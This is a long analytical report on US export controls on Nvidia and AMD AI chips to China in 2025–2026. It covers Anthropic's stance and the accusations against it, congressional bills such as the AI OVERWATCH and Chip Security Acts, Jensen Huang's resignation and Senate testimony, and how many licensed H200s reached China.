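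Theft could make chip controls matter less. The forum post that quoted Amodei's January 2025 essay objected that China and several other countries would be able to steal the first extremely capable models almost at once. The writer's partial answer was that a thief without enough chips could not run a stolen model on a large scale. If so, the H20 matters more than its computing power suggests, because it is best at running models.

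Much of this depends on how soon AI becomes much more capable than humans. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* the controls tied the case for selling to that timing. Safety advocates tend to expect such AI soon, and developments over the past year have supported their view. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

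### Anthropic's interests and the donors

Amodei's critics say that he is protecting his business. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, made this charge in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). On the American right, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that his proposals, including chip controls, would conveniently crush his competition.

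Anthropic stands to gain from restrictions on chip sales to China. Chinese companies charge less than American ones for capable models, and they could serve more customers if they had more chips. Anthropic also needs enormous amounts of computing power, so it benefits when chip manufacturers serve American buyers first.

Anthropic has also acted, or appeared to act, against its own interests. Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Cuts Off CCP-Linked Firms From Claude AI*. At Davos, he attacked the H200 sales even though Nvidia was an investor in Anthropic. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted that Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion in the company.

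The lost revenue is weaker evidence than it looks, because cutting off Chinese firms also makes it harder for competitors to distil Anthropic's models. A better test came in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering barring US companies from using Chinese open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. A ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competition from its home market. Amodei opposed it, saying it would protect American AI companies without making anyone safer. His opposition is evidence that he doesn't support every restriction that hurts Chinese rivals, but it doesn't prove his motives on chips, where his beliefs and his company's interests align.

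Critics have also questioned who is behind the wider campaign, as Sacks did when he endorsed the post blaming "Never Trumpers" for the AI OVERWATCH Act. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* accused "Anthropic's policy network" of begging for government intervention to serve the company's selfish interests. Amodei did thank Carson, among others, for comments on a draft of his June essay, but asking an ally to read a draft is ordinary in Washington and doesn't show that Anthropic directs ARI.

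Money from donors who worry about AI raises much the same question as Nvidia's donations to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. It is a reason to check a group's figures, but it would not explain why the Heritage Foundation and Steve Bannon opposed Nvidia, since they had their own reasons. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, made the reverse accusation at the committee meeting in January. Axios quoted him as saying that influencers had spread lies about the bill "at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists". Like the original accusation, his went further than anyone had shown.

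### Safety advocates and hawks

Amodei and the hawks take nearly the same position on the chips themselves. Both think computing power is China's main weakness, fear what the Chinese military would do with more of it, and want Washington to stop smuggling and remote access as well as sales. Amodei's chief worry, that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent military superiority, is similar to Pottinger's.

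They differ over what the United States should do with its lead. David Feith told senators that a conservative could want light regulation at home and strict controls on exports to China. Amodei wants both domestic regulation and export controls to be strict. He has proposed letting the government block the release of an American model that fails safety tests, and he would give up some of the American lead to slow AI development. Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown in September by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins."

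Safety advocates and hawks also differ over China's part in the outcome. Many hawks expect a long rivalry and see little to negotiate. Amodei thinks safety testing will eventually have to include China, and he hopes his proposed coalition of democracies would one day expand to the whole world. So a safety advocate might, in principle, accept chip sales as part of an agreement that both sides could verify, while a hawk would see the same sales as arming an opponent.

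By 2026, the revenue share mattered little to AI safety groups or Anthropic. Amodei's July statement on chips does not mention the 25 per cent tariff on H200s, which would not reduce the dangers he described.

None of this softened the opposition to the sales. ARI had objected to the H20 before the first restriction became public, and was lobbying for a congressional veto within weeks of the H200 approval. In January, July and September 2026, Amodei opposed selling powerful chips to China. In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI if China joined a verifiable freeze. He still listed chip controls as a way to slow it down.

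## How congressional committees responded

Congress never voted on the H20 or H200 approvals because the law did not give it a vote. Members wrote letters, questioned officials and drafted bills, but none of this stopped the approvals in 2025. By December 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, although none of these bills would permanently ban the H200.

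### From letters to the GAIN AI Act

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 July 2025, days after Nvidia said it would get H20 licences. He argued that the Commerce Department had been right to stop the sales in April and should keep the ban because the chip would help Chinese developers build AI for the military. A week earlier, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had asked Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang not to meet companies tied to the Chinese military during his trip to China.

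Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, had also opposed the H20 reversal. When the 15 per cent charge became public in August, he asked what legal authority the administration had for it. He argued that officials could not treat the same export as both a security threat and a source of revenue. Moolenaar criticised the charge too, because it could give the government a reason to grant more licences. A letter from either of them did not oblige Lutnick to act.

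The GAIN AI Act, which Banks led in the Senate, was the first serious attempt to change the law. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The bill did not ban any chip, so Nvidia could still have sold an H20 to Tencent, subject to the usual licence, if no American buyer was waiting for it. In a shortage, though, orders from American data centres could have kept Chinese buyers waiting indefinitely.

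The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text. Khawam attributed this to lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 included a protection for American orders similar to the one in the GAIN AI Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can remove the rule's protection on its own, but removing the Act's would have required another act of Congress.

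On 4 December 2025, as negotiators were finishing the defence bill, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act. For 30 months, it would have required the Commerce Department to deny licences for any chips more advanced than those China could already buy. That would have blocked H200 sales but not H20 sales. Trump approved H200 sales to China four days later.

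Democratic senators called the H200 decision a serious economic and security failure and warned that the chips would make China's weapons more lethal. Moolenaar predicted that China would copy Nvidia's technology, mass-produce it and then try to put the company out of business. He also wrote to Lutnick again, disputing the claim that Huawei already had comparable products. Like the conservative hawks outside Congress, he did not direct his complaint at Trump.

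### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, soon after the H200 announcement. The version his House Foreign Affairs Committee considered in January divided chips by performance, as the table shows.

| Chip | Treatment if the buyer is in China |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Probably below the limits on computing power, but its memory bandwidth may bring it under review |
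| Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X | Notice to Congress and a 30-day review |
| Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips | Commerce must refuse the licence |
| New chips that reach the performance level for review | Commerce must refuse the licence |

The last row covers chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. These chips could be banned even if they are weaker than the H200, so Nvidia would gain little from designing another model for China just below the top limit.

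For an H200 licence, the process would run as follows.

1. Nvidia applies, and the Commerce Department and the other reviewing departments examine the application as they do now.
2. If Commerce wants to approve it, Commerce notifies the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days beforehand, or 60 days during the summer recess.
3. During that period, the House and the Senate can pass a joint resolution against the sale.
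4. The resolution goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.
5. If the resolution does not become law, Commerce can issue the licence.

A president whose administration wants to approve a sale will probably veto a resolution against it. With every member voting, an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so 34 senators could sustain the veto. The Constitution also gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a resolution. If he used all of them, Congress would have less than three weeks of the 30 days for the original votes and the override.

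Congress reviews arms sales in the same way. By Khawam's count, members have introduced about 300 resolutions against these sales, and none has ultimately blocked one. Given that record, Congress would be unlikely to stop many H200 licences by formal vote.

The arms sales process has still influenced what presidents sell, mostly before the formal notice arrives. The State Department usually tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence 20 to 40 days before that notice. Staff ask for classified briefings and look into the buyer. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally delays the formal notice while the two sides negotiate. Holds have no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite one.

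Khawam doubted that this cooperation would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose. That seems right for the Trump administration. Notice would still have some value because the committees would learn the quantity and buyer before the chips shipped, and the administration would have to defend each sale publicly if members objected.

Some opponents of the bill also argue that it intrudes on the president's power over foreign affairs. This is a weak objection, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president controls exports under authority that Congress delegated to him. Congress took back some of that authority in a defence bill for the 1999 financial year, which moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department over fears that technology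 was leaking to China.

The ban on Blackwell sales is easier to criticise because it has no waiver, even for an emergency. Khawam could not think of a plausible emergency that would require sending such chips to China, Russia or Iran, but he worried that a ban written into law would outlast the reasons for it. He thought Congress could give itself a chance to review Blackwell licences too, instead of banning sales. Hawks would find that too weak, since the only barrier to selling the most powerful chips would be a review that a veto can defeat.

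The bill would also benefit chipmakers and cloud companies by letting American cloud providers that meet security and ownership standards send chips to their own data centres in most friendly countries without some of the licences they now need. Americans for Responsible Innovation had stressed this provision in its fact sheet for Republicans.

### The committee vote of 21 January 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Khawam does not name the two opponents or give their reasons. They may have shared the objection, then circulating among conservatives, that the bill would weaken Trump in negotiations with China. Even if both were Republicans, nearly all the Republicans who took part supported the bill while David Sacks was publicly attacking it.

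Moolenaar cosponsored the bill. In the Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026), he said that Congress had a responsibility to make sure American chips were not "fueling the Chinese Communist Party's military modernization or surveillance state." He did not mention the 25 per cent charge, which the bill, as Khawam describes it, does not change.

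Lutnick defended the administration's policy to Congress the following month, saying Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licence terms. But the committee's vote had already shown that many members did not want to leave those terms to the Commerce Department.

### Would the bill stop H200 sales?

The committee's text would have temporarily stopped H200 sales. It would have cancelled every existing licence for chips in the review category and required Commerce to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. After that, Commerce could approve sales again with 30 days' notice. If the notice period could not begin until the freeze ended, sales could resume about six weeks after the administration submitted its strategy. The administration would decide when to submit it, so the bill alone could not keep the H200 out of China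 for long.

The committee's text was much stricter on Blackwell chips. It would have banned their sale for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Khawam explained that the performance limits would stay fixed for at least 24 months after the administration submitted its strategy. Any later change would need the agreement of other departments, consultation with Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security.

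By December 2026 the ban had become shorter. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described a version that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had backed the bill's new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

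The shorter, 18-month ban would give Trump time to try to approve Blackwell sales before he leaves office, though he would probably still have to notify Congress. If the defence bill became law at the end of December 2026 and the ban began at once, it would end in June 2028, almost seven months before his term does. A two-year ban starting at the same time would last until the final weeks of his term. Under the committee's text, the two-year ban would probably have outlasted his term, because the 24 months began only when the administration submitted its strategy.

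The December version would not end H200 sales either. Faisal reported that Washington still allowed them case by case, and the 30-day review would apply to each new licence. He did not mention the cancellation of existing licences. If negotiators removed that provision, Nvidia could keep using the licences it already holds. The immediate effect would be small in either case, because Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

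### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). It would require a way to check where advanced chips are after export, and exporters would have to report any that were diverted or tampered with. The check could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a "ping", in which the chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."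 But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia has since announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its software for tracking processors, which makes the industry's claim harder to believe. The act would do nothing about H200s sold to China under licence, because those chips are allowed to be there.

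The MATCH Act targets sales of the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips. Ricketts introduced it with Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim. The Commerce and State departments would ask allied governments to match American limits on selling this equipment to China. If they did not do so within 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, mainly ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators then agreed that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a complete ban. The MATCH Act would not limit Nvidia's sales, and it could make Chinese companies want American chips more by slowing Huawei's production. Hawks see this as a reason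 to pass it together with the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### Back to the defence bill

In July 2026 Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 financial year, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. This did not guarantee that it would become law. The Senate's bill the year before had included the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators dropped it.

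The Senate then put off the defence bill until after the November elections. Senate Democrats used Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington to press for votes on the chip bills. Schumer, their leader, accused Trump of negotiating away the country's export controls. Warren said that Congress should set the policy by law and that Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table." A White House spokesman replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies "flow overseas" and that Trump had the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

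Roll Call, which reported these exchanges, also described heavy industry lobbying. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders in September to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that even the impression of growing government control would make foreign customers distrust American products. Foreign buyers might well dislike chips that report their location to a system required by American law, but the chips are hard to replace, and customers who aren't smuggling them have less to fear from a location check than from a ban on sales to their country.

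The industry had won with similar arguments in 2025. Over the next two months, the Republicans who could still have kept the bills out changed their position.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Some of the reports said the former executive was suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). A Justice Department official has said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

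On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). He was describing other members' views and did not promise to support a particular bill. The remark was still notable because Johnson and the president who had approved the sales are both Republicans.

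Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November. It said his return posed no security risk, citing input from senior levels of the US government. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked what that view was based on, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. Mast said Huang still owed Congress answers under oath. Several lawmakers said his return made tighter controls on chip exports more urgent.

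Trump and Vice President JD Vance had campaigned for Huang's return, so Republicans who criticised it were also criticising a decision by the president. Kight (2026) reported in *Republicans are finding their voice* that no Republican senator had publicly defended Huang. Cotton, Ricketts, McCormick, Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida, a close Trump ally, had questioned the board's decision. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called for "strong, bipartisan export-control measures".

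Republicans had also just lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. One senator told Kight that colleagues pushing back against Trump "understand their future depends on it." The election losses may explain the timing better than any new evidence about the chips, since the H200 was no more powerful in November than a year earlier and supporting Trump on it had become less useful to Republicans.

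Megaspeed was suspected of diverting chips to China without permission, a separate issue from the sales that the H200 approvals allowed. Evidence of smuggling directly supports the case for the Chip Security Act. It supports the AI OVERWATCH Act less directly, by giving Congress a reason to doubt that the Commerce Department, which also handles enforcement, should make licensing decisions alone.

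### Three days of questioning

Huang gave a closed interview to three House committees on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, gave one the next day. Teter described refusing the 15 per cent payment on the H20 in his interview.

Senator Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, publicly raised another part of the interview on 3 December. He said Teter had been able to help shape the Commerce Department's export rules before they came out, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). Kim said Teter had also shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

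Agencies often consult companies about technical rules, and Nvidia knows best what its chips can do. Sharing drafts with the Chinese customers the rules are meant to restrict would be harder to defend. If Kim's account is accurate, Alibaba may also have known more about American export policy than the committees that oversee it.

Huang then appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in a public hearing that lasted more than three hours. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" and that the committee would find out who knew about it. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." His opening statement dealt with smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access, but did not mention the chips that the administration had approved for sale (Hendrix, 2026,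 *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

In her opening, Warren said the main questions were about how Huang had put security at risk for profit "and why our government let him do that," not about his private life. She accused him of lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

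Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, though he said he could not recall important details of the sales to Megaspeed. The New York Times had reported that Nvidia shipped Megaspeed more than $800 million of advanced hardware over eight months. His admission weakened one of Nvidia's main defences by making it harder for the company to argue that tracking is unnecessary.

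Banks described Nvidia's campaign to make him abandon the GAIN AI Act, then asked Huang, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

### Scott's endorsement and the Lutnick subpoena

Shortly before the hearing began, Scott approved adding all three chip bills to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. House and Senate leaders had already accepted the measures, and Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker who still had to agree.

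Scott also ordered Nvidia and its board to preserve records on suspected chip diversion, the company's internal export reviews and its dealings with the Justice Department, according to *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip* (Williams and Cirrone, 2026). He and Warren said they were open to subpoenaing the whole board.

The committee then turned to Lutnick. Some administration officials had come to believe he was delaying action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that other departments had agreed to put the company on a list of security threats but that Commerce "has the pen". Lutnick had agreed to testify on 10 December, withdrawn, offered a closed interview and then accepted a public hearing on 17 December. He wrote on X that he had "nothing to hide".

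Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed letting Scott issue a subpoena if Lutnick failed to appear. The committee agreed by voice vote, with no audible objection. Tillis said the authorisation should prove unnecessary because senators could take Lutnick at his word (Faisal 2026, *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*). Even so, Republicans rarely prepare to compel testimony from their own president's cabinet.

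Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also wanted to hear from Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He asked why the Commerce Department had "allowed all these Nvidia chips into the hands of the Communist Party of China." His question could apply to both the licensed H200s and the smuggled chips, and the 17 December hearing was the committee's best chance to ask Lutnick about them.

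As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill. Trump's position on the chip provisions was less clear than his support for Huang. His administration had opposed the GAIN AI Act, and Sacks had opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January.

A veto would be risky for Trump because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and the chip provisions would be a small part of a very large bill. When he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other provisions, Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* suggested that a bill on chip exports might also win a veto-proof majority. Trump would have a better chance of stopping the provisions if he persuaded Republican leaders to remove them before the vote,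 as the White House helped to do in 2025.

### Which Republicans moved

The table gives an early public step by some of the Republicans who mattered most to the legislation.

| Republican | Public step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cotton | Introduced the Chip Security Act | May 2025 |
| John Moolenaar | Wrote to Lutnick against H20 sales | July 2025 |
| Jim Banks | Led the GAIN AI Act in the Senate | Autumn 2025 |
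| Pete Ricketts | Introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act | December 2025 |
| Brian Mast | Introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act | December 2025 |
| Mike Johnson | Described growing consensus for limits | November 2026 |
| John Thune | Called for export control measures | November 2026 |
| Tim Scott | Endorsed the three chip bills | December 2026 |

Moolenaar has the clearest record of consistently opposing the sales, since he objected to both the H20 and the H200 and then cosponsored a bill to review licences. Banks also worked against sales to China from 2025 onwards, although the GAIN AI Act would have allowed some of them. Cotton said in November 2026 that he had warned the administration "from the start", but he was talking about smuggling and remote access. His main bill also deals with smuggling, so it is weaker evidence of his view on licensed sales.

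Johnson, Thune and Scott were cautious at first and only later came to support new limits, or at least to accept that Congress wanted them. None of them appears to have campaigned for the sales before then. Their shift mattered more than another letter from a committed opponent, because leaders and committee chairs decide what goes into the defence bill.

Several other Republicans' positions on the sales are less clear. Cornyn, Cramer and Rick Scott criticised Huang's return, but someone can think Nvidia should have a different chief executive and still want it to sell older chips to China. Their votes on the defence bill will not make their positions clear either, since senators have many reasons to support a bill that funds the armed forces.

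The scandal probably had less effect in the House. Mast's committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act ten months before Huang resigned, with only two votes against, and had approved the Chip Security Act unanimously. In the Senate, Banks had won a place for his measure in July. The scandal mainly made it much harder for Republican leaders to remove the bills quietly in December, as they had removed the GAIN AI Act.

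### What Democratic control would change

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. This is why supporters were so determined to use the 2026 defence bill, even though the next Congress should be friendlier to them.

The largest change will be who runs the investigations. Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee, and Meeks, who pressed Teter about the H20 payment, is the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs. As the majority, Democrats could call hearings and issue subpoenas without a Republican chair's agreement. If the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law, notices of planned H200 sales would go to these two committees. Their chairs could ask Commerce to hold back a sale, as they do with arms sales, but Commerce could refuse.

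Democrats would still need Republican votes to block a licence over Trump's veto. Talking Points Memo quoted Cramer's prediction that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and several Republicans on her committee would keep pursuing Nvidia even if Trump pressed his party to stop. Kight was more cautious and expected Republicans to defy the president on particular issues, but not routinely. Republicans may also find it easier to question Huang than to join a Democratic inquiry into what Trump and his cabinet did for him.

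At the December hearing, Warren went beyond sales to China, saying that Congress needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promising to fight for that in the next Congress. Many Republicans who agree with her about exports want light regulation at home, so a bill that combined the two subjects could lose their votes.

The payment might also get more attention. Democrats such as Krishnamoorthi and Meeks have questioned its legality since 2025, while Republican sponsors have focused on the chips. As Khawam, Roll Call and Faisal describe them, none of the three bills would end the 25 per cent tariff. A Democratic majority could hold hearings on it, or amend ECRA to extend its ban on licence fees to tariffs. Trump could veto the amendment, and Republicans who voted to restrict the chips would have less reason to override him on the payment than on the chips.

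## How many chips were licensed and how many reached China

By May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to China, but probably only tens of thousands had reached the mainland by November. A licence lets a company ship a chip, but the company may decide not to, Chinese customs may turn it away, and the buyer may leave it in a warehouse. People on both sides have quoted a figure for one of these stages as if it were for another.

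### The licensing records

Representative Brian Mast published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. BIS normally keeps such records confidential, but ECRA allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that 3.4 million chips were requested, so BIS had approved about 26 per cent.

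The US records of AI chip approvals for China run from December 2025 to May 2026 and include chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed the approvals for some of the best-known buyers.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
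| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

These add up to 572,000 chips, and other approvals make up the remaining 308,000 or so. The tables, dated 11 May, mark the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped". BIS kept approving sales after that. By mid-July a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had permission to buy, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), so the total licensed is probably higher now.

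Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list does not itself forbid exports, and the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) noted. The four companies' licences cover 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total approved. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that listed companies had received over 30 per cent of the AI chips sent to China, but the records cover approvals and do not show who received any chips.

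Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, saw restraint in the approval rate, since BIS approved only about one in four of the chips requested. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because seven of the approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that BIS set a standard limit on what each buyer could get from each supplier. Tencent and ByteDance each got twice that amount by using both suppliers. A uniform limit reduces the number of chips going to China, but it doesn't show that officials examined individual buyers closely. The applications wouldn't have helped them much, because Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every one.

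Nvidia replied that its "limited shipments" were legal and that BIS had authorised them. BIS said several agencies took part in its decisions. Mast also objected that Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts, but he did not say BIS had approved sales to them.

### Beijing's restrictions

Nvidia had already sold very few H20s under its American licences. At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. TrendForce reported that the H20 brought in about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025. Colette Kress, who had thought up to $5 billion was possible, said large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. At $11,500 a chip, the roughly $60 million Nvidia earned under its H20 licences would have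 paid for about 5,200 chips.

Beijing was more selective about the H200. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models. The Information, which reported this, said the approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, the officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

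This division suits China's chip industry because Huawei's chips cannot yet match the H200 for training, but the company can serve inference customers while it improves them. The policy also lets Beijing admit more H200s if Huawei falls behind schedule, or fewer if it catches up.

Chinese companies appear to be short of H200s as a result. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, roughly three times the price a year earlier. These quotes may not have led to sales, but sellers could hardly ask so much if companies had all the chips they wanted. The quotes are evidence against Jensen Huang's statement in May that China had "all the chips they need".

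### Deliveries from July to November

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China. "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial," he said, according to Quaggin. He was referring to shipments under American licences to the mainland and Hong Kong, not smuggled chips. He also said that Congress had a confidential list of the applications and their status. At least some members could therefore have known the scale of the approvals months before Mast published them.

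ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough power to run them. The May records list only 75,000 Nvidia chips for each company, so either BIS approved more later or the 100,000 figure is imprecise.

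Sales then rose quickly. On 17 November Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. The quarter began almost two weeks after Kessler testified, so this figure does not contradict his testimony. Nvidia did not say how many chips it had sold, but $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 120,000 H200s at an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 each.

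Fewer than that seem to have crossed into the mainland. One person told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). If "several" means three to five companies, that is 30,000 to 50,000 chips in total. Intermediaries had brought in small additional quantities by indirect routes.

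Nobody has published a count of the licensed chips that are running. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported a Chinese university's October announcement that it was buying two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Some H200s were therefore for sale in China, but the price doesn't show whether they arrived under licence. Nvidia may not know how many licensed chips are running either. Representative Gregory Meeks said that the company's general counsel, Timothy Teter, knew of no checks on H200s after they were shipped to China (EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026)).

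### Are there 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong?

Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to go to the mainland. The report is good evidence that a large stock existed, and Beijing's import policy would explain why one had built up. But the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, and neither the Hong Kong government nor Nvidia responded to Reuters' questions.

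Nvidia's revenue looks much too low for 600,000 chips to have reached Hong Kong. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October. In the previous quarter, H200 shipments there made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, or less than $1 billion. Even if all the revenue from both quarters had paid for the chips in Hong Kong, they would have cost under $5,700 each, about half the price of the much weaker H20.

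A stock of 600,000 licensed H200s is also only barely consistent with the licence records. At least 300,000 of the 879,868 chips in the May records were AMD's, which leaves at most about 580,000 for Nvidia. To reach 600,000, Nvidia would have had to ship everything BIS had approved by May and some of what BIS approved later. It would also have had to do this in less than four months, because Kessler called the total trivial in mid-July.

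Several things could explain the difference between the figures. Nvidia may have delivered chips that it had not yet counted as sold. Some of the stock may have come from traders or other countries outside the American licensing programme, which would make it evidence about smuggling more than about the approvals. The two sources may also have repeated a wrong estimate. A licensed stock of 100,000 chips or fewer would fit Nvidia's accounts far better.

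### Nvidia stops shipping

Kress also said on the November call that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

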